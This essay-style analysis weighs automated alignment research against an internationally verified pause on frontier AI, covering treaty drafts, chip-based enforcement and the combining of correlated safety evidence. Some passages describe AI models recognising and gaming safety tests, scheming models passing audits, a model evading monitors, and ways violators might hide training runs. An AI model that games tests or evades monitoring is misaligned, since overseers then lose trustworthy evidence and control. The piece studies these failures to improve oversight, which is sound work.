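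Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

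Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. China's official news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It isn't clear whether the officials' dialogue met separately.

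None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The talks still have some value, since governments that can't agree on how to report an accident are unlikely to agree on how to inspect a data centre. A working channel, with named staff and a tested procedure, would be a small step towards a treaty. So far the talks have produced an unwritten understanding about weapons, which counts as a statement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December.

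### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei says he wants a slowdown, not a halt. He argues that with a halt, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first reason is an argument against stopping unilaterally. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. Anthropic seemed more open to this in June, when it wrote that the world should have the option "to slow or temporarily pause" development. Scientific American reported that Anthropic suggested a global mechanism loosely modelled on missile treaties. Anthropic could want the option without wanting to use it yet, but Amodei now calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible.

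Amodei's belief that companies can build AI safely matters most, because if they can't, a delay in the benefits would be a minor loss by comparison. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would discover that he was wrong. Anthropic could partly answer this complaint by publishing in advance which test results would make it stop. Unless it does, people outside the company have little reason to rely on its promise to stop.

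MIRI's case for a halt already contains an answer to Amodei, which is that a slower company still has to succeed on the first critical try, and the remaining research could take generations. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in two years without a slowdown. An extra year would be enough if alignment needs three more years of work, but would achieve very little if it needs thirty. Amodei and MIRI disagree mainly about how much work remains, and about whether people can trust AI to do most of it.

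Other critics oppose any government-imposed slowdown. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never addresses how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep others out. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Hot Air claims that the outside evaluators would come from a network with close ties to Anthropic.

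The worry about evaluators is a good reason to have a public body choose several independent ones. The worry about officials is harder to answer, because a regulator with the power to stop dangerous training runs could also stop harmless ones. But that worry applies even more strongly to a halt, which would need inspectors with greater powers, in many countries, for much longer. Neither objection shows that AI is safe enough to develop at full speed.

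thezvi has the opposite concern, that the rules would be too weak. He supports Amodei's proposals but doubts that a company would find it hard to satisfy a requirement for risk reports or audits without becoming safer. He also thinks the companies have not fully delivered the employee-like access they promised, since they have trade secrets to protect.

A slowdown could make a later halt easier. A halt would need the same embedded evaluators, reporting rules and power to block training, and an agency that could repeatedly extend a 90-day wait would already be close to having the power to stop development. But a slowdown could also reduce the political pressure for a halt. If politicians pass a mild law and believe they have dealt with the problem, they may not pass a stricter one until there is a disaster. The details of the law should show which outcome is more likely. A waiting period that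 always expires on schedule helps only bootstrapping, while one that lasts until the developer has demonstrated safety could help both bootstrapping and a halt.

### How far confidence should move

The delays give bootstrapping a little more time, and they show that a company will sometimes stop before an incident forces it to. If a record like this were 55% likely given that bootstrapping works and 50% likely given that it fails, a reader who had put the chance of it working at 23% should raise that to about 25%.

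The evidence on whether a halt would work partly cancels out. Lawmakers are now proposing bans and the two main rivals are talking, but Trump opposes controls and Amodei opposes a pause. If the probability of seeing this mix were 0.50 assuming a halt would work and 0.45 assuming it wouldn't, a reader who gave a halt a 20% chance of working should move to about 22%. The ratios in the table below are again invented.

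| Next development | Bootstrapping, from 25% | Halt, from 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic misses its safety targets, extends its delay past January, and outside evaluators confirm it | 30% | 24% |
| A US law requires every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days | 35% | 27% |
| A US law bans superintelligence and gives an agency power to stop training | 21% | 46% |
| The US and China agree to limit training, with inspections | 33% | 74% |
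| Another year passes with essays and pledges but no new law or costly delay | 21% | 16% |

A ban lowers confidence in bootstrapping because it could end the chain before the agents are good enough to finish the work. An inspected limit on training raises confidence in both plans because it could either slow the chain down or develop into a halt. Anthropic's decision in January will probably come before either. If Anthropic starts pre-training on schedule, confidence should hardly change unless the company also publishes what it achieved in the extra six weeks.

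## Whether a pause could be verified and enforced

Even if the United States and China wanted to stop training stronger AI, neither would keep to an agreement for long if the other could break it unnoticed. Inspectors would have to track five things.

| What inspectors track | Evidence they can use | How a violator might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, customs and tax records; serial numbers | Smuggling; chips sold before the records began |
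| Data centres | Satellite and thermal images; site visits | Many small sites, or sites inside other facilities |
| Electricity | Grid records; heat | Private generators |
| Training runs | Code, data and traffic between chips | Disguising training as ordinary use |
| Research | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Small secret teams, since ideas need little equipment |

Training a frontier model is much easier to detect than most forbidden research, because tens of thousands of chips have to work as one machine. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that the chips train a model in steps, and each chip must share its results with all the others before the next step begins. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 of them draw 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. But 1,000 chips draw only 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a factory, so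 a pause is easier to enforce if dangerous training needs a lot of hardware.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a treaty text for MIRI. It measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, and measures hardware against Nvidia's H100 chip. The main steps are:

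1. Within 120 days, each country finds every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, moves it to a declared site and registers it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.
2. Countries update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors supervise the destruction of broken ones.
3. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that already exists.
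4. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must show inspectors their code and data and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
5. Countries also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would help people evade inspection.
6. If a country breaks the rules or stays outside the agreement, the others start with diplomacy and sanctions, and can go on to disrupt its project by other means.

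The draft exempts clusters smaller than 16 H100s because even 16 running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

MIRI's upper limit is far below today's frontier. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip were only as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of its top speed, five months of training would take about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the limit. A thousand hidden H100s could exceed the limit within a month, but with present methods they would need about 40 years to match Astra. The low limit gives inspectors a safety margin, because somebody could exceed it on a small scale without getting near the frontier.

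The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if governments control only compute, progress continues through better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Having so few people to monitor may no longer be enough if AI systems can do the research themselves, and a ban on training doesn't stop anyone from using existing models to do that research.

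### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed enforcing a pause on frontier AI development by changing which chips are made. Fithian and two of his co-authors summarise the plan in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips suited only to inference, which means running a finished model. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available, and inspectors would have to monitor the old ones until they were gone. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research at internationally governed sites. The authors think such a pause could last a decade or more.

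Inference and training need different hardware. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that a graphics chip uses less than a tenth of its arithmetic capacity while generating text, though it needs a lot of memory. A designer could therefore remove much of what makes a chip good at training without making it much worse at inference.

Another option is to build one model permanently into the chip. Taalas, a Canadian company, already does this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. That model is far smaller than a frontier model, and no one had independently confirmed the speeds Taalas claims. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* reports that analysts doubt businesses want a chip they can't update with a newer model. A pause would weaken that objection because fewer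 new models would come out.

The main advantage of this plan over MIRI's is that it would shrink the world's supply of training hardware. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that if chip production continues during a pause, a country that cheats has more hardware each year, so it can match the most capable AI from before the pause sooner. MIRI's draft would track new chips but let factories keep making them. Scher and colleagues accept that this could leave little time to stop a country that openly quit the agreement. If governments instead dismantled the chips and factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

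Current training methods expose a weakness in the plan. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at a task, which is inference. A violator could do that part on permitted chips and need training-capable chips only to update the model. Chips that run only approved models would make this harder, and Holliday, a co-author, says designers could build such chips.

As a simpler stopgap, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a country could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. This needs no new hardware, but inspectors would have to check how companies were using ordinary chips.

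### What helps the inspectors

Both plans benefit from a concentrated supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* adds that a $400 million machine is much easier to trace than a $40,000 chip. China has tried to build its own complete supply chain and can make the second-best type of lithography machine, but Fithian says it still needs foreign components.

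Fithian also argues that cheating would have to be enormous to matter. China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, he says, so it could hardly hide a project big enough to overtake the frontier while appearing to use its chips for something else. Businesses also record expensive equipment in their accounts and tax returns, which would help inspectors find chips already sold.

A violator has to stay hidden for an entire training run. If inspectors had a 20% chance each month of noticing the run, they would catch a five-month run 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), but a one-month run only 20% of the time.

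Chips could also enforce some of the rules themselves. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that generates a random number and runs only if it receives a licence for that number, signed with the regulator's private key. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. An old licence is useless because it was signed for a different number. The paper's calculations assume two licences a day, which suggests that a regulator could stop a chip within about half a day by refusing to renew its licence. Existing chips don't have this circuit, so the method would help only with new ones.

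### What shrinks the hardware

Efficiency is the biggest threat to a long pause. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. That estimate used data up to 2023, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 5.3. Let g be the yearly factor:

chips needed after t years = chips needed now ÷ gᵗ

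Suppose a dangerous model would need 100,000 chips for five months today, and inspectors reliably notice any run of that length that uses more than 1,000. The limit fails once the model needs only a hundredth as many chips:

years until the limit fails = log(100) ÷ log(g)

| Yearly efficiency gain | Chips needed after 3 years | Chips needed after 5 years | Years until the limit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
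| 1.3× (invented, if research limits work well) | 45,500 | 26,900 | 17.6 |
| 1.8× | 17,100 | 5,300 | 7.8 |
| 3× | 3,700 | 410 | 4.2 |
| 5.3× | 670 | 24 | 2.8 |

If efficiency improved 3× a year, the model would need only about 15 chips after eight years. A ten-year hardwired pause therefore requires much slower progress than in the past, a condition stated in the proposal. Progress should slow because researchers would have far less hardware for testing new training methods, but AI could speed it up. If AI doubled the pace of efficiency research, a yearly gain of 3× would become 9×, and the limit would fail after about two years.

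Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. After a similar jump during a pause, inspectors could be watching for training runs far larger than developers would then need.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. On that view, whether a pause is enforceable depends on when it is attempted as well as on political will.

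Distributed training could lower the number of chips inspectors would find at any one site. Separate clusters train copies of a model and combine their results only occasionally, so they need less communication. MIRI's draft would count networked chips as one cluster, limit their total memory, and ban research on improving distributed training. Inspectors would still have to discover that the clusters belonged to the same project.

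Anyone can download an open-weight model, and governments cannot recall the copies by treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. The agreement would limit further training on these published models, but if one were already dangerous, governments would have to police its use, which is far more intrusive than limiting training.

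The leading AI developers have a short lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and if both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years. Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models, so the six-month figure also roughly indicates how far open models trail. Some of these companies may be catching up by copying. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reports a White House official's allegation that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model with help from American models, on Nvidia servers in Thailand. If copying explains much of their speed, progress in open models should slow soon after they catch up with the paused frontier models.

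The same article shows that governments are far from knowing where all the chips are. Taiwan had just indicted nine people over smuggled servers, and Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in nearby countries.

### Cheating and concentration of power

*Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a joint pause can leave two countries better off and still give each a reason to advance in secret. Fithian and his co-authors reply that governments know they will deal with each other again, so the losses if the agreement collapses may outweigh a quick gain from cheating. That argument works for most treaties, but it is weaker here if a country expects superintelligence to give it permanent dominance, because then it needn't fear retaliation. A government has much less reason to cheat if it thinks superintelligence would kill its own people too, so enforcement depends partly on what leaders believe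 about alignment.

Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on Koopmanschap and Barten's post, is that inspectors can't treat a busy data centre as suspicious if people may still run existing models. Inference-only chips are a good answer once they have replaced the old ones. Until then, inspectors need reliable tools to tell training from inference, and Fithian concedes that these are still in development.

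The powers needed to enforce a pause could also be abused. Governments would track researchers and control most AI hardware, and the companies with approved models could become protected monopolies. Fithian and his co-authors want regulation to prevent such monopolies. Scher and colleagues admit the risk of authoritarianism but think the present course is worse, since it could leave an aligned superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. This argument should persuade people who expect alignment to succeed, but it is weaker on MIRI's own view that nobody would control the superintelligence. On that view, the reason to accept these powers is to avoid extinction.

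### Demonstrations and setbacks to watch for

So far, the evidence for enforcement consists mostly of designs and facts about supply chains. Existing policy is patchy. In early 2026, the US Commerce Department drafted an export rule that would have required foreign buyers of medium-sized clusters to accept American inspections. It withdrew the draft in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The concentrated supply chain makes a halt more credible, but the lack of any tested inspection system makes it less credible by about the same amount, so a reader who gave a halt a 22% chance of working can keep that estimate. The likelihood ratios below are invented.

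| Development | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in a halt, from 22% |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese inspectors regularly visit each other's data centres | 4 | 53% |
| A pilot finds nearly all the secret training runs that a rival team stages in a large data centre | 1.8 | 34% |
| A national law creates a chip register and pays for inspectors | 1.6 | 31% |
| An open-weight model matches the best closed model | 0.5 | 12% |
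| A developer matches Astra from scratch with a hundredth of its hardware | 0.3 | 8% |

The pilot could begin without a treaty. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US to speed up work on verification technology, even though they are unsure that slowing AI down is worthwhile. They also suggest using the existing talks with China to prepare verification measures. A pilot should publish how many staged violations it missed and how often it falsely accused honest operators. It should also repeat the test with smaller and smaller training runs. The size at which inspectors start to miss them would show how many years a pause could remain enforceable as training becomes more efficient.

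## Adding up indicators that are not independent

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several indicators is correct only if their results are independent given whether the plan works. Often they aren't, because a single hidden flaw can distort the results of several tests.

### Three tests with one flaw

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer gives a model three safety tests. A safe model passes each with probability 0.9, and an unsafe model normally passes each with probability 0.3. But there is a 0.2 chance that the tests share a flaw, such as being easy for the model to recognise. In that case an unsafe model also passes each with probability 0.9.

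For a single test:

P(pass | unsafe) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42

One pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.42, or 2.14, in favour of the model being safe. Somebody who treats three passes as independent would cube this and get about 9.8. But either all three tests have the flaw or none does, so the correct calculation is:

P(three passes | safe) = 0.9³ = 0.729

P(three passes | unsafe) = 0.8 × 0.3³ + 0.2 × 0.9³ = 0.0216 + 0.1458 = 0.1674

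likelihood ratio = 0.729 ÷ 0.1674 ≈ 4.4

Starting from 50%, three passes should raise confidence in the model to 81%, not 91%. The error gets worse with more tests.

| Passes in a row | Ratio if the tests were independent | Correct ratio | Factor added by the latest pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 21 | 4.8 | 1.09 |
| 10 | About 2,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

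For n passes, the correct ratio is:

likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × (1/3)ⁿ)

The last term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the ratio approaches 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5, and never exceeds it. Multiplying the ratios is still fine if each new one takes the earlier results into account, as in the last column.

If an unsafe model has passed all three tests, there is an 87% chance that the tests were flawed (0.1458 ÷ 0.1674). Most of the remaining doubt is therefore about the flaw, and more tests with the same flaw can't remove it. A different kind of evidence, unaffected by the flaw, can reduce that doubt. With a likelihood ratio of 2.14, it would raise the combined ratio from 4.4 to 9.3. Even a weak result with a ratio of 1.2 would raise it to 5.2, which is higher than any number of extra tests of the original kind could raise it. Researchers could also investigate the flaw. If they could justify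 lowering its probability from 0.2 to 0.05, the three existing passes would give a combined ratio of 11.7.

Agreement can even lower confidence, as Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues showed with police line-ups in *Too good to be true* (2016). They assumed that in a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased one, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise confidence in the suspect's guilt from 50% to 95%. If only one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three. Real witnesses make mistakes, so perfect agreement suggests something is wrong with the line-up.

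The same could happen with AI if a schemer that recognises tests is more careful than an honest model. Suppose the schemer passes flawed tests 99% of the time, while a safe model still passes 90%. The likelihood ratio then peaks at 3.4 after three passes and falls below 1 after 17. In a record that long, an occasional honest-looking mistake would be more reassuring than a perfect score.

### Which indicators share a flaw

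UK AISI's sabotage tests, Petri audits and OpenAI's test of whether models stay within scope all become less informative if models recognise that they are being tested. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for good results on all three would therefore greatly overstate the combined evidence. The table lists some other weaknesses that several indicators share.

| Evidence | Shared weakness | Evidence that mostly avoids it |
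|---|---|---|
| Sabotage tests, Petri audits, scope tests | The model may recognise a test | Incidents in ordinary use; average performance on matched everyday tasks |
| AI monitors, graders and auditors from one developer | They may have the same blind spots | Human specialists; machine-checked proofs |
| Monitoring of reasoning, counts of evaluation awareness | The model may leave things out of its written reasoning | Records of actions; tools that read activations |
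| Auditing games | Planted flaws may be too easy to find | Natural flaws that other evidence confirms |

The evidence in the last column is useful because its faults differ from those of the evidence in the other columns. For example, companies choose which incidents to disclose, and a proof that a program works provides little evidence about an AI's aims.

Using AI judges from several developers only partly avoids shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make similar mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This is a problem for bootstrapping because people would rely on AI judges most when the models are most capable.

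*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind models on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. At a correlation of 0.78, averaging three equally good forecasters would reduce random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The models' shared blind spots are probably smaller than these correlations suggest, since an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

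Bad results can share a cause too. GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety research, wrote less readable reasoning and was better at evading monitors. One unusual training run could explain much of this, so counting each result as separate evidence would overstate the case against bootstrapping.

This affects the reader whose confidence in bootstrapping fell from 40% to 25% over seven sets of evidence. That reader used a ratio of 0.77 for the decline in readable reasoning, after counting Astra's poor work on safety research. If the right ratio was 0.9, given what the reader already knew, their confidence should now be about 28%.

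### How engineers map dependence

Safety engineers face this problem when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, they check the logic of the argument and look for reasons it might be wrong before they estimate how confident to be in it.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines the claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its AI offline within a week. This claim is a small part of a safety case, yet it depended on seven judgements. If they were independent, 95% confidence in the claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). But they probably aren't independent, because the same staff and budget might support several of the steps.

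Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, now recommend choosing how to calculate confidence according to how the parts of an argument fit together. They start with three claims that engineers believe with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the claims fit together | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All three must be true, and nobody knows how they depend on one another | At least 55% |
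| All three must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each supports the conclusion, but the doubts about them overlap completely | 90% |
| Each supports the conclusion, and the doubts about them are independent | 99.7% |

The same three judgements can therefore justify almost any confidence above 55%. A developer who publishes only the final figure leaves out the most important assumption, which is how independent the indicators are.

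A Bayesian belief network makes such assumptions visible. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact, arrows from each node to the nodes that depend on it, and a table of probabilities for every node. A network for the three safety tests would have one node for whether the model is safe and another for whether the tests are flawed, with arrows from both to every test. Software can then calculate the answer and show how it changes with different assumptions.

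In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers write both a program and its tests from the same specification, so an error in the specification can spoil both. A correct program passes 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one 33%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3.0. If the engineers first require good evidence that the shared specification is testable, an incorrect program passes only 13% of the time, and the ratio rises to 7.5 without any more tests. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a network to study a combination of testing and formal verification, which are less likely to fail for the same reason.

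A network's main weakness is that it includes only the dependence somebody has noticed. Software can't derive that dependence from the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked from the air" the probabilities in their example, and they value networks mostly for showing which assumptions matter. A badly designed network can also give absurd answers. They describe one in which confidence that engineers had listed every hazard could fall from 99.9% to 0.01%, while confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%.

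Bowkis and colleagues suggest that belief networks could help with overall safety assessments, but they expect dependencies in alignment research to be hard to map. Three papers can depend on one another even if every pair looks independent. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at the same time.

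One proposal is to test whether AI agents can forecast related events. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster who gives a 25% chance that both will happen is treating them as independent. If the events nearly always happen together, the right answer is close to 50%. Agents that reliably get such questions right might help with safety assessments, though alignment research rarely has known answers to check their forecasts against.

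Barrett and colleagues propose using language models as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities in a safety case. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but if the models share blind spots, the panel can make the same mistake every time.

Developers can at least allow for the chance that the whole argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give this formula:

overall risk = P(argument is right) × risk if it is right + P(argument is wrong) × risk if it is wrong

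Suppose a safety case gives a risk of 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the case is wrong, and if it is wrong the risk is 20%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. Nearly all of this comes from the chance that the case is wrong, so lowering the 0.1% further would barely reduce the overall risk.

### What people say would change their minds

Few people in this debate have named a definite result that would change their minds. Among the critics, Bowkis and colleagues come closest. They write that automated alignment would be more likely to work if researchers could predict how training on easy tasks carries over to hard-to-supervise ones, or could supervise those tasks in a way that handles dependent evidence. They don't say how well either would have to work.

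In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) says he thinks AI is rapidly automating the technical work, but people still have to judge whether a precise research question captures the original worry. In March 2026 he thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. If blinded experts find that agents match senior researchers at making this judgment by mid-September 2027, he was too pessimistic.

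Carlsmith calls failure on several fronts "unfortunately plausible". His argument implies that he should lose confidence if even the first automated researchers needed conceptual advances that people can't make, or if those researchers schemed and developers couldn't detect or prevent it. According to *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, the plan depends on an automated researcher being easier to align than artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas). Amodei hasn't said which results would make Anthropic stop.

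These criteria conflict. Several years of good experimental research by agents should reassure Carlsmith, who wants to use that research to improve how people judge other research. It should reassure Bowkis and colleagues much less, since they already expect agents to do well on work that people can check. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that experiments depend on conceptual work, because researchers may not be measuring what they think they are. If the commenter is right, many successful experiments could share one conceptual mistake, and Carlsmith should give them less weight.

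Rogero's objection creates a worse conflict. Agents that could do excellent conceptual research would show that Africa was too pessimistic and would partly satisfy Bowkis and colleagues. But Rogero expects an AI that good at alignment to notice that its own aims differ from people's, so the same result should worry him more. Only separate evidence that the agents are loyal could satisfy everyone, and that evidence can't come only from tests the agents might recognise.

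### Same ratios, different plans

People can also agree about all the evidence and still prefer different plans. Suppose Ana starts by giving bootstrapping a 50% chance of working and a halt 15%, perhaps because engineers often solve problems by trial and error and governments rarely give up a powerful technology. Ben starts by giving bootstrapping 20% and a halt 40%, because he thinks alignment has to work the first time and knows that governments have agreed to arms control before.

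They then agree that the evidence has a combined likelihood ratio of 0.5 for bootstrapping and 1.1 for a halt. Ana's probability of success moves to 33% for bootstrapping and 16% for a halt, while Ben's moves to 11% and 42%. If each chooses the plan more likely to work, Ana still chooses bootstrapping and Ben still chooses a halt, though neither has made a mistake with the evidence. Ana would switch only if the combined evidence were more than five times as likely in a world where bootstrapping fails as in one where it works.

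More arguments about the ratios won't settle this, so Ana and Ben would do better to discuss where their starting points came from, or to look for a result strong enough to change one of their choices. They may also disagree about how bad it would be to be wrong. Somebody who thinks a long halt would cause many deaths by delaying medicine might choose bootstrapping at odds that Ben would find unacceptable.

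### When to hedge

Hedging means putting some effort into each plan. Suppose bootstrapping has a 25% chance of working and a halt has a 22% chance. If people could pursue both at full strength, and the plans failed independently, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.75 × 0.78, or about 42%. If the halt could work only in situations where bootstrapping would also work, the chance would still be 25%. The actual chance is probably between these two figures, because the plans share some needs but not others.

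Splitting the effort also lowers each plan's chance of success. If the two chances fell to 20% and 17% and the plans were independent, the chance that at least one works would still be about 34%, compared with 25% from bootstrapping alone. If both chances were halved, the combined chance would be only 22%, and concentrating on bootstrapping would be better.

Hedging between the plans is reasonable if they are likely to fail for different reasons and a modest effort on one does little harm to the other. A funder can pay for both better auditing tools and better ways to detect secret training runs. Governments can register chips and test inspections while companies continue alignment research, so that a halt is still possible if the research goes badly. But a halt that covers only half the world's frontier developers may achieve much less than half of what a full halt would, because the others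 can keep going.

Some decisions have no middle option, such as a legislator's vote on whether to ban training stronger models. If the evidence is nearly balanced, it makes sense to prefer the mistake that would be easier to undo. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public, but a later legislature can repeal a ban. The delay would still do harm, and competitors abroad might have moved ahead by then.
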